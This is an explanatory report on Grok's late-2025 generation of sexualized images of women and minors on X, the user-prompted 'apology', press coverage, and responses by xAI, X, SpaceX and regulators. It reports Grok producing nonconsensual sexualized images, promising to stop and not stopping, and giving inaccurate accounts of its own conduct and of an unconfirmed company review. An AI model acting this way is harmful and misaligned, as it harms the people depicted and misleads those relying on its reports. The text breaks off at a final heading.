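# Grok's apology for sexualized images of minors, and who answered for them

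## What did Grok do, and how did the apology come to be written?

Grok is a chatbot, a program that writes replies to typed messages, and it can also create and edit images. Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, released it in 2023. xAI also owns the social network X, formerly Twitter, and has built Grok into it. The company has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket maker, and now calls itself SpaceXAI, but this report uses xAI, its name during these events.

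On 28 December 2025, Grok posted a sexualized image of two young girls on X. Three days later a user had Grok write an apology, which several news outlets reported as though someone responsible had admitted fault. According to estimates published in January, Grok posted between 1.8 million and 3 million sexualized images over nine to eleven days around the New Year.

### How a request becomes a public picture

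Grok has its own account on X, @grok. When a user mentions @grok in a post, usually a reply to someone else's post, the software publishes an answer in the same thread without an employee writing it. If the post above contains a photograph and the user asks for a change, Grok replies with an edited copy that anyone who opens the thread can see. Most image generators show their results in a private window, a contrast Parker Molloy (2026) stressed in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*.

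For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image.

Users had been making such edits for months by then. On 6 May 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported in 404 Media that users were having Grok undress women in photographs, down to swimwear or lingerie, and that the edited image often appeared directly under the woman's own post. Grok refused requests for complete nudity, in one case citing privacy and consent just after producing a picture of the same woman in her underwear. According to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, Grok began to refuse requests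 to undress women after the article appeared. The refusals did not last. That summer xAI introduced "Spicy Mode", a setting that permits sexually suggestive content. A reporter for The Verge who tried it in August got topless videos of a famous singer without asking for nudity.

In the last days of December, X added another feature, which lets any user edit any image on the network. 512 Pixels' *Grok Gleefully Makes Heinous Content* quotes The Verge as saying that the person who posted the image is neither asked for permission nor notified. The Scottish magazine Holyrood gives the launch date as 29 December. If that is right, the image of the two girls was made a day before the feature launched, using the older method of tagging @grok.

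### From the image to the note

X has since suspended the account of the user who asked for that image. Grok complied with the request. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), which covered this and similar pictures, noted that xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited the sexualization of children. The date of 28 December comes from the apology note, which is generated text, but the image certainly existed by 30 December, when another user questioned Grok about it.

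The London Economic's *Grok says 'Meesa so sorry' for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026) describes the exchange. The user first asked Grok to estimate the girls' ages, and its estimate was early to mid teens. The user then asked about the law. Grok's reply classed such pictures as CSAM (child sexual abuse material), cited a section of the US criminal code and listed penalties of five to more than twenty years in prison. After that, the same user asked for the apology. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica, quoted by 512 Pixels, gives the instruction as "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened to anyone lacking context."

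The four-sentence note is addressed to "Dear Community" and signed "Sincerely, Grok". The first sentence begins "I deeply regret an incident" and describes the image, with the girls' estimated ages as 12 to 16. The second is an admission of breaching "ethical standards and potentially US laws on CSAM". The third cites "a failure in safeguards" as the cause and includes an apology for any harm, and the last is an assurance that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues".

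Much of the apology's content was in the conversation before anyone asked for one. Grok had already given an age estimate and a legal opinion, and the user had asked for remorse. The apology added the failed safeguards and the review, neither of which xAI had confirmed. Gizmodo and other outlets pointed out at the time that a user had prompted the text and that the company had not issued it.

Published accounts disagree about when the note appeared. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* dates it to 28 December, the date of the image, but the copy of the post in the same article is dated 1 January. The Daily Beast, an American outlet, gives Wednesday 31 December, while the British London Economic shows a copy dated 1 January. Time zones would explain the difference between those two. Bouchaud's report links to a post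 in which Grok acknowledged abuse, which is probably the note, though Bouchaud does not quote it. The number in the post's address on X encodes the time of posting, which was 00:38 on 1 January in London and 7:38 in the evening of 31 December in New York.

Other users soon asked Grok for different versions. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reprints its reply to a request for "a defiant non-apology". The reply also uses the greeting "Dear Community", but it dismisses the complaint with "It's just pixels", suggests that the offended log off, and closes "Unapologetically, Grok". 512 Pixels dates it to 2 January without giving an hour, so it may still have been 1 January in time zones farther west. Someone else had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*. That version, from 2 January, keeps the incident, the ages and the reference to US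 law, all in dialect.

Meanwhile, Grok kept answering questions about its own conduct. On Thursday 1 January, according to The Daily Beast, it acknowledged "isolated cases" in which users had received images of minors in minimal clothing. On Friday it contradicted that reply, telling a user, "I don't generate any images of children in bikinis". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a further post on 3 January, in which Grok wrote that "we" had found lapses in safeguards and were "urgently fixing them", though no one at xAI had announced a fix.

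Grok also apologized when women protested under altered pictures of themselves, and it promised to remove the images, according to the Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story. In many cases the images stayed up and Grok continued to generate new ones.

### How many images there were

The image of the two girls came before the sharp rise in Grok's output. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that the @grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days up to 30 December. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Between that day and 8 January the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many. The new editing feature had arrived at almost the same time, so it is hard to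 tell how much of the increase Musk's post caused. Both totals are counts based on data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They include images of every kind, and the sexualized share is much harder to establish.

Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reviewed public requests to Grok during ten minutes around midday in New York on 2 January and found 102 attempts to have people in photographs shown in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so a later count would have missed them. WIRED, in a passage that Techdirt quotes, counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes on 6 January.

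Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic AI-made images of real people), analyzed the account's output for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The Star reported that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, against an average of 79 an hour for the other five leading sites for such material. Oh's figure comes from a single day at the height of the surge, so it can't reliably be extrapolated to a month. It may even be low for that day. Oh put the sexualized share of Grok's images at 85%, which would imply a total of about 7,900 images an hour, whereas the Times's total averages about 20,000. Oh's data may have included only some of the images.

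The 2% figure for minors comes from Bouchaud, who gathered 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January and had Gemini, a Google model, assess each one. Gemini classed 53% as showing people in minimal attire and 2%, or roughly 400 images, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. The 2% includes eighteen-year-olds, who are adults, and people in ordinary clothes, so it does not measure how many images sexualized minors. Bouchaud checked those images by hand and found 30 of young, sometimes very young, women and girls in minimal attire. But the sample was a small part of what Grok posted that week, and most of the week fell before the surge, so "isolated cases" was already a poor description on the day Grok generated the phrase.

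The two figures in the millions are extrapolations. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to classify them as sexual or not, and checked a selection by eye. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million, most likely contained sexualized images of women.

The higher estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, which took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, covering 29 December to 8 January. (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the end date as the 9th, but the eleven days it mentions end on the 8th.) The table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows the calculation. CCDH used AI to help identify 12,995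 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualized, and scaled this up to 3,002,712. It identified 101 sexualized images of children and scaled those up to 23,338.

CCDH has been in conflict with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X and lost in the first court. Its total is still of the same order of magnitude as the newspaper's, and differences in method explain most of the gap. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, covered two more days, and treated anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. Neither study measured consent, so CCDH's three million would include a beach picture that a user requested of himself.

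The estimate for children is much less certain than the one for all sexualized images, because it rests on those 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The choice of week and the reviewer's criteria matter more. Bouchaud's rate of 30 in 20,000, applied to the same 4.6 million, would give around 7,000. It seems safe to say there were thousands of such images, but only the first digit or so of the 23,338 figure is meaningful.

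AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of the images that the @grok account posted to X on 13 and 14 January, down from about half at the turn of the year. Users could still generate far more explicit pictures on Grok's separate website and app than those on X.

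## Does an apology written by a chatbot count as an apology?

Much of the press covered the apology note, and Grok's later replies on the same subject, as though they were statements from a spokesperson. CP24's *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026) preserves the first version of a Reuters story from 2 January. It cites Grok as the source for both the finding that safeguards had lapsed and the news that improvements were coming. Reuters then rewrote the story around its own count of requests and changed the headline to "Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women and minors". Techdirt pointed out that the web address still contained the old wording.

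Most other outlets did not change their headlines. Newsweek's included "Grok Apologizes", as did The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls*, although The Hill mentioned in the text that a user had asked for the apology. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* described a later reply as an "admission". Two outlets attributed the words to Grok's owners. The Daily Beast's headline, *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*, presented them as a confession by X, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism* wrongly reported that the people behind the chatbot had apologized.

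Reporters had some excuse for relying on Grok's posts. xAI answered their questions with an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies", so these posts were the only words on the subject they could quote. The @grok account had also carried real company statements. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that in July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler, the account posted that "we" were working to remove the offending posts. Readers therefore can't tell from the account name alone whether a person at xAI or the software wrote a given post.

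Several technology writers objected within about a week to how the apology was reported. *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* (Orland, 2026) first presents the defiant reply as Grok's position, then reveals that a user had asked for it. Orland argued that reporters would never have run that reply as an official statement, but they ran the remorseful one, which a user had also requested. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, called the headlines false and saw no evidence that xAI believed anything had gone wrong. Parker Molloy argued in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* that the headlines harmed readers, who would conclude that someone at xAI had found the fault and was fixing it. Molloy thought the automatic email should have been the headline.

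Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, compared the coverage to quoting Google's search results as Google's official response to a scandal. Lorenz also listed Ars Technica, Orland's outlet, among the offenders, which was partly fair. The site published Belanger's (2026) *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* on the same day as Orland's article. Belanger wrote that Grok had "admitted" to generating the images, but also explained that the apology came from a user's request and not from xAI.

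### Why the reply follows the request

Grok's replies come from a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text it starts from includes the user's request, the posts in the thread and hidden instructions from the company. Developers also train these models on examples and ratings of good answers, which makes them more likely to do what the user asks. If a user requests a heartfelt apology, "I deeply regret" is a likely opening and "big deal" a very unlikely one, while a request for defiance reverses those odds.

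The thread about the two girls is close to an experiment, because the subject stayed the same while the request changed. By Orland's account, the defiant reply came on the Thursday night, roughly a day after the remorseful note. The Jar Jar Binks version, which The London Economic quotes with lines such as "Dis violated da ethical stuffs", follows the original almost sentence by sentence because the original was in the thread for the model to rework. If the first note had expressed a settled attitude, one would expect some resistance when users asked for its opposite or for a comic version, and there is no sign of any.

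In one exchange that went differently, dril, a well-known comic account on X, told Grok to "backpedal on this apology" and to call its critics "the real pedophiles". According to Belanger, Grok answered "No can do—my apology stands" and added that calling people names wasn't its style.

The refusal shows that a prompt doesn't fully determine the reply. Training and the company's hidden instructions also affect it, and xAI can change those instructions at any time. NPR traced Grok's behavior in July 2025 to an update that told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. But the refusal is poor evidence of conviction. dril had asked for both a retraction and an accusation of pedophilia, and Grok's stated reason for refusing concerned only the accusation. Another user asked for a defiant reply without the accusation and got one. Models also select tokens partly at random, so the same request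 can succeed once and fail the next time. Telling these explanations apart would require running dril's prompt many times, with and without the accusation. The defiant reply, which was in the same thread, also contradicts Grok's statement that "my apology stands".

### Regret and standing

The critics tend to mix two separate arguments. Molloy writes that Grok "is not a sentient entity capable of speech acts, blame assignment, or remorse", and later that no one at xAI had said anything. Lorenz moves between the same two points. The argument from xAI's silence is stronger because it doesn't depend on any theory of what happens inside a language model.

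The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), studied utterances that perform an act instead of describing one. Saying "I apologize" in the right circumstances is apologizing. Austin divided the ways such an act can go wrong into misfires and abuses. In a misfire, the act doesn't take place, often because the speaker lacks the position it requires. For example, a passer-by who smashes a bottle against a new ship and shouts a name has not named the ship. In an abuse, the act takes place without the feelings or intentions that should accompany it, so someone who apologizes without being sorry has still apologized, though insincerely.

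On Austin's account, a lack of feeling would make the note insincere at worst, like many corporate apologies. A company has no feelings, and the press officer who drafts its statement may have none about the matter, but the statement still counts because the company authorized someone to make it. Nobody at xAI had authorized the note beforehand or adopted it afterwards. If Musk had reposted it on 1 January with the words "this is our position", it would have become xAI's apology, no matter who or what had drafted it.

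There is no good evidence that Grok felt regret. If it did, it could perhaps apologize for its own part, as a junior employee might, but it still couldn't accept blame on xAI's behalf or order a review. A headline saying that X had admitted fault would be just as wrong.

Austin's standard is low, and some people will feel that an apology without remorse isn't real. Nick Smith sets a much higher standard in *I Was Wrong* (2008), a philosophical study of apologies. His full apology involves emotions and intentions, but it also requires an agreed record of the facts, an acceptance of blame by someone with the standing to accept it, recognition of the victims, and reform and redress. The note fails several of these tests for reasons unrelated to sentience. It is addressed to a "Community", not to the girls or their families. It offers no redress, and the only reform it mentions is the unconfirmed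 review.

The lack of anyone to keep Grok's promises affected Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with Musk and later sued xAI. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that when she objected to altered pictures of herself, Grok acknowledged that she didn't consent but kept producing them, in more explicit forms. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, she added that Grok had said it would make no more such images of her, and that some of the later ones used photographs of her at 14. The Daily Beast describes a thread in which she repeatedly asked for a picture to be removed while Grok kept apologizing and claimed that her case was under urgent review.

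The evidence for the explicit promise is weaker than the evidence for the images. Fortune's reporters looked at several of the images themselves, but the promise is known mainly from St. Clair's account. The Associated Press attributes a similar promise to "the platform", made after she reported the images to X. Grok and X's complaints staff may each have promised something, or news outlets may have described one promise in two ways.

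A promise from Grok would fail because Grok generates each reply from the text supplied to it, and a promise in St. Clair's thread wouldn't normally be part of that text when a stranger elsewhere asked for a picture of her. To keep the promise, someone at xAI would have had to build a block on such requests.

### The note as an incident report

Even if the note fails as an apology, it could still be a useful source of facts. It has roughly the form of an incident report, in which engineers set out what happened, why, and what they are doing about it.

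The apology describes "an incident", which is literally true of the image of the two girls but misleading as a report, because there were others. Reuters identified several cases of sexualized images of children, in addition to the thirty pictures of young women and girls that Bouchaud found by hand. Belanger describes a video by a user who had asked Grok to estimate the ages of people in such pictures. Grok estimated that two were under 2 years old, four were between 8 and 12, and two were between 12 and 16. Its guesses about age are weak evidence in any one case, but the apology gave readers no indication that there was more than one case to look into.

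The note attributes the images to "a failure in safeguards". This may be partly right. xAI's policy prohibited sexualizing children, and Grok refused some requests, so some safeguards probably existed. But "failure" suggests a malfunction, and there was already reason to suspect the design. Tyler Johnston, director of the watchdog group The Midas Project, told Reuters that his group and others had warned xAI in August 2025 that its image generator was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized". Molloy cites a Business Insider report from that September in which twelve current and former xAI workers described regularly encountering sexual material involving child abuse while working on Grok. If people inside and outside the company could see the danger months ahead, "failure" is too generous a word. Grok also had no engineering records from which to diagnose a failure.

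The note also included the claim that "xAI is reviewing". Belanger checked the feeds of Grok, xAI, X Safety and Musk and found no official acknowledgement of the problem. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the first official response, on Saturday 3 January, blamed users and announced no repairs to Grok. Someone at xAI may well have been reviewing something on New Year's Eve, but if so, the claim was right by luck.

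The note's legal claim is suitably cautious, referring only to "potentially US laws on CSAM". The reply of 30 December, from which that claim probably derives, was more specific and cited "ENFORCE Act 2025" alongside section 2252A of title 18 of the US Code. The ENFORCE Act was not law, though the Senate had passed it on 16 December, according to the Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025). It still needed approval from the House of Representatives, as the child-safety nonprofit Thorn noted. The last action that LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records is from 17 December, when the House held the bill at the desk.

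Section 2252A is an existing statute, and the *ENFORCE Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would amend it. Grok presented both as being in force. A lawyer would quickly catch the error, but most people reading the thread would not. Belanger correctly described the act as a bill, but in the same passage relied on Grok's conclusion that its images broke federal law.

The note was right about the most important facts, that the image existed and that Grok had made it. xAI had not said even that publicly. A reporter could reasonably have treated the note as a tip, found the image, confirmed it and published without quoting Grok's regret. But someone who read only the note couldn't tell which parts came from the thread and which the model had generated just because they were plausible.

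Research on how well language models explain their own behavior is another reason for caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

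In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced the internal steps by which a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method children learn at school, instead of the steps it had used.

Models have some access to their internal states. In a later experiment, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model identified the concept about 20% of the time under the most favorable settings. None of these experiments involved Grok, and newer models may do better. Orland's citation on this point is weaker than it looks. The phrase "brittle mirage"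 comes from a 2025 study of small models whose step-by-step reasoning broke down on unfamiliar problems, which is a different matter from self-report.

However, even perfect introspection would not have let Grok verify the note's claim that xAI had started a review, because that depended on what people at the company were doing.

### When a company must answer for its chatbot

A company can still be responsible for what its chatbot writes. Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that travelers could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. They could not, and Moffatt sought the $880 difference. Air Canada tried to disown the chatbot's answer. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* reports the February 2024 decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The British Columbia tribunal understood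 the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea.

The airline lost on a claim of negligent misrepresentation. According to the legal site Mondaq, the claim required that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on it. Few readers of the apology note could show anything similar, because they didn't act on it. St. Clair's position is somewhat closer to Moffatt's if she held off on other steps because Grok had told her the images would stop.

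A German order is more directly relevant because it concerns the @grok account itself. In August 2025, Grok replied to a German user with a list of organizations that supposedly depended on state money, including the campaign group Campact, which denied receiving any. On 23 September, the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction forbidding the account's operator to repeat the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* identifies the operator as xAI. The court held the operator responsible for the account's statements, even though an AI had written the post, because the operator had made them its own by presenting them on the account.

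Other German courts have since reasoned along similar lines. In May 2026, according to the law firm CMS, a court held a company responsible for its chatbot's false statements about its directors' professional titles. The same month, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for false claims in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, according to the trade site PPC Land. The Google ruling exposes a weakness in Lorenz's comparison, because ordinary search results are mostly other people's words, whereas Grok's replies, like the overviews, are text that the company's own product generates.

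xAI does have a disclaimer. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in the version effective from April, warn that output may be wrong or offensive and may not represent the company's views. But those terms exclude Grok on X, they postdate the note, and a contract with users wouldn't obviously bind an outsider like Campact.

A company can be liable for a statement without having meant it or admitted what it describes. US federal rules of evidence let one side use a statement against a company if the company authorized or adopted it, or if an agent or employee made it within the scope of the job. xAI had not adopted the note, and it would be a stretch to call a chatbot an agent in that sense. The Hamburg reasoning doesn't make the note a confession either, because if xAI made the apology its own by letting it appear on the @grok account, it did the same with the defiant reply.

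## What did xAI and X themselves say and change?

In the first days of January, the people running xAI and X said almost nothing in public about images of minors. Reporters got the automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies". But within hours of the apology note, Musk reposted a Grok picture of a SpaceX rocket in a bikini, according to Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children*. On Friday 2 January he shared another, of a toaster in a bikini, and commented, "Not sure why, but I couldn't stop laughing about this one". Gizmodo allowed that Musk might have missed the note. That explanation is less plausible for the Friday post, because the images of minors were international news by then.

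One named employee, Parsa Tajik of xAI's technical staff, came close to acknowledging a fault. In a reply on X quoted by CNBC, Tajik thanked a user for flagging the problem and wrote that the team was looking into tightening the guardrails further. Tajik did not explain the cause or apologize, and a reply to one user is hardly a company statement, but it gives some support to the apology note's claim that xAI was reviewing the matter.

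### Blaming the users

The first official statement came on Saturday 3 January. Musk posted that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X Safety then quoted his post and repeated the threat almost word for word, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026). It added that X removes CSAM, permanently suspends accounts and works with the authorities where necessary. Musk followed up with "We're not kidding", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Grok Users After CSAM Images*. Ars Technica noted that X Safety did not apologize for the way Grok worked.

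X was right to blame people who asked Grok to undress children, but its comparison of them to uploaders is poor. An uploader already has the illegal picture, whereas a Grok user supplies an ordinary photograph and a sentence. xAI's software then makes the illegal picture, and the @grok account publishes it.

X also didn't explain how it would catch offenders. Ars Technica reported that X finds most uploaded CSAM automatically by hashing, and had suspended more than 4.5 million accounts in one year under that system. Hashing software computes a digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with a list of fingerprints from known abuse images. A picture Grok has just generated isn't on any list, so X would have to screen requests or use software that judges what a new picture shows. On 12 January, a legal scholar writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) still found it unclear what action,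 if any, X had taken against users, although it had at some point suspended the account behind the image of the two girls.

X seems to have conceded more to the Indian government. DW reported that India had ordered the company to take corrective action and to report on it within 72 hours. On 11 January, Indian news outlets quoted unnamed officials as saying that X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 items, deleted more than 600 accounts and promised to follow Indian law. If that is accurate, X admitted a fault to India that it had not admitted to its users. But the wording comes from the officials, who may have made an ordinary compliance letter sound like a confession. X's next public statement, three days later, contained no admission of fault.

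### "Literally zero"

On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", and added, "Literally zero." His denial and the apology note can both be true, because the note described two girls in "sexualized attire". The complaint was about images of children in underwear and bikinis, and almost nobody had accused Grok of posting naked children on X.

Even for nudity, Musk's denial covered only what he knew. A week earlier, WIRED had published findings from AI Forensics about some 800 images and videos recovered from Grok's separate website. The researchers thought slightly under a tenth of them appeared to involve minors in sexual material. Most of those were in an anime style, but some were photorealistic. Judging age in a generated picture involves some guesswork, so the findings don't prove Musk wrong, but they do mean someone at xAI should have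 checked before he wrote "zero".

Musk spent the rest of the post defending Grok's design. He wrote that Grok makes images only at a user's request and that it refuses illegal requests, a claim SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported. He acknowledged that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might occasionally produce something unexpected, and said the company would then fix the bug immediately. "Hacking" fits poorly with the reported requests, which were plainly worded. Gizmodo, relying on a timeline that Grok itself generated, describes the request about the two girls as one for "sexy underwear", and the requests that Reuters collected on 2 January were just as plain.

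### What the product changes left open

The first change, which was unannounced, was to the media tab on Grok's profile, a gallery of everything the account had posted. The tab had filled with sexualized pictures, and Gizmodo reported that it was eventually disabled. This made the pictures harder for people to browse and for researchers to count, but they stayed in the threads where Grok had posted them.

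On 9 January, @grok began answering image requests from non-paying users with a message that the feature was for subscribers, and a link to subscribe. The Verge pointed out that free users could still press the "Edit image" button on X, or use Grok's website and app, so the image tool was not behind a paywall, despite many headlines saying it was. Free users had lost only the ability to have @grok post an altered picture in a public thread.

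That still did some good, because many women, and everyone else reading their posts, found out about the pictures through the public replies. It may also explain why AI Forensics found a much smaller share of such images on 13 and 14 January than at the turn of the year. The next change came too late to explain much of that drop. Other possible explanations are that xAI quietly added filters or that users lost interest in the trend.

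X Safety announced the next change on 14 January. It contained two rules that many reports ran together:

- The @grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied everywhere, to paying users as well.
- X would block users from *generating* images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", in the words that SiliconANGLE quotes.

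Editing starts from a photograph, but generating an image can take only a famous person's name. Under the second rule, users in countries without a law against such images could still request a picture of an actress in a bikini. Users could also easily evade the location blocks with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. Both rules covered only clothing, although some users had been asking Grok to add blood and bruises to women's faces and bodies. As worded, the rules also applied only to Grok on X, not to the separate website and app, where the most explicit material was.

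Reporters soon tested the new rules. Nine Reuters journalists gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, often with a warning that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later that month. Reuters found that the public @grok account had largely stopped posting such images, but that the chatbot still made them in private. On 26 January, twelve days after the announcement, CBS News reported that verified X users and users of the website and app could still use Grok to digitally undress people.

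The Reuters rates, 82% and then 67%, come from small sets of prompts that the reporters chose, so the difference may be due to chance. Both rates are still far too high for a block that works apart from a few gaps.

By 19 March xAI had restricted Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, to paying subscribers on the website and app too, closing the free routes that the January paywall had left open. Requiring a subscription gives the company payment records that could help identify offenders, and it probably deters casual users, but it does not change what Grok generates for subscribers.

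On 11 June, WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. Even a perfect filter on new requests would leave old pictures online until someone removed them, and users were still making new ones that month.

### The apology of July 2025

xAI had dealt with an earlier failure quite differently. Four days after Grok's antisemitic replies of 8 July 2025, a thread appeared on X that began with an apology for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". In it the company traced the replies to an update in a "code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning the software that assembles instructions and posts before the language model receives them. For 16 hours, old code in that update had made Grok prone to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI wrote that it had removed the code and restructured the system, and it promised to publish the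 new system prompt, as Grok's hidden instructions are called.

The @grok account published all this, so reporters who took the January note for a company statement had a recent precedent. But the July apology was a thread of its own, and it included the number of hours a piece of code had been running, which a chatbot is unlikely to have known. The January note was a reply to a user's instruction, but people mostly saw it in screenshots and quotations, which left out that instruction.

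xAI could have avoided the confusion, because it has a company account as well. In May 2025, after Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI used that account to explain that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt. If it had done the same in July, readers would have had a simple rule for telling a company statement from a generated reply.

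The historian Angus Johnston objected to the July explanation, saying that in one of the most widely shared cases Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself, with no bigoted post in the thread to echo. The explanation was therefore probably incomplete, though it was specific enough for an outsider to check.

xAI had published no such post-mortem of the image failures by December 2026. Its public statements don't explain whether Grok made any estimate of age before editing a photograph, or why it had stopped refusing to undress women after doing so for a time in 2025. Nor do they identify the safeguard that failed on 28 December, if there was one. After X announced its January changes, Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, called a development in the case "welcome" but was still seeking "answers into what went wrong". The companies have since had to answer some questions from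 regulators, including Canada's privacy commissioner, but that is different from volunteering an explanation to the public.

The company may have stayed silent on its lawyers' advice. Offensive speech is mostly legal in the United States, so apologizing for it carried little legal risk. Making or distributing CSAM is a crime, and a company statement that "our safeguards failed" would help plaintiffs. I suspect this matters more than any change in attitude between July and January, though nobody at xAI has said so.

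### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and soon afterwards prepared to sell shares to the public, which required it to disclose its risks. Reuters saw the draft prospectus in April. Neither SpaceX nor xAI immediately responded to requests for comment, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), which carried the Reuters story. SpaceX released the first public version, its *Form S-1* (2026), on 20 May.

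In its amended filing, the *S-1/A*, SpaceX disclosed investigations in the United States and abroad into allegations that people had used its AI products to create nonconsensual explicit images or "content representing children in sexualized contexts". It also disclosed proposed class actions and warned that it could lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". SpaceX presented the claims only as allegations and referred to "misuse" of its products, much as X Safety had.

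A few lines earlier, however, SpaceX names Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode and warns that such features carry "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". X had told the public in January that the problem was people who typed illegal requests, but SpaceX, its parent company, told investors in May that a product setting made such images more likely.

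One shouldn't read too much into this warning. *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026) points out that companies routinely list potential risks before a stock-market listing, and that shareholders can sue over any they leave out. The warning is about possible future events, and the passage doesn't explain what caused the past ones.

The same prospectus describes a much stricter process for rockets. After several Starship test flights went wrong, SpaceX led investigations, and the US aviation regulator had to approve and verify any corrective actions it required before the next flight. Grok's image tools faced no such condition and stayed available in most countries while xAI changed them.

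The filings also give a very rough measure of the company's legal exposure. Zeff and Dave (2026), in *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, reported that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for litigation losses as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about sexualized images. By August the figure was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). US accounting rules require a company to record a loss once it is probable and can be reasonably estimated, and recording one isn't an admission of liability.

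Both totals cover more than the Grok images. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists privacy and patent disputes alongside the deepfake cases. The $176 million drop could reflect settlements paid in any of these, or a lower estimate of what they will cost. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 30 September refers investors back to the risk warnings in the company's prospectus and previous quarterly report.

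## What have regulators, prosecutors and courts done?

On 11 June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, announced that xAI and X Corp., which runs X, had broken PIPEDA, the country's federal privacy law for businesses. The ruling carries no fine because the commissioner has no power to impose one. Most of the other official cases are still open.

### Canada's finding

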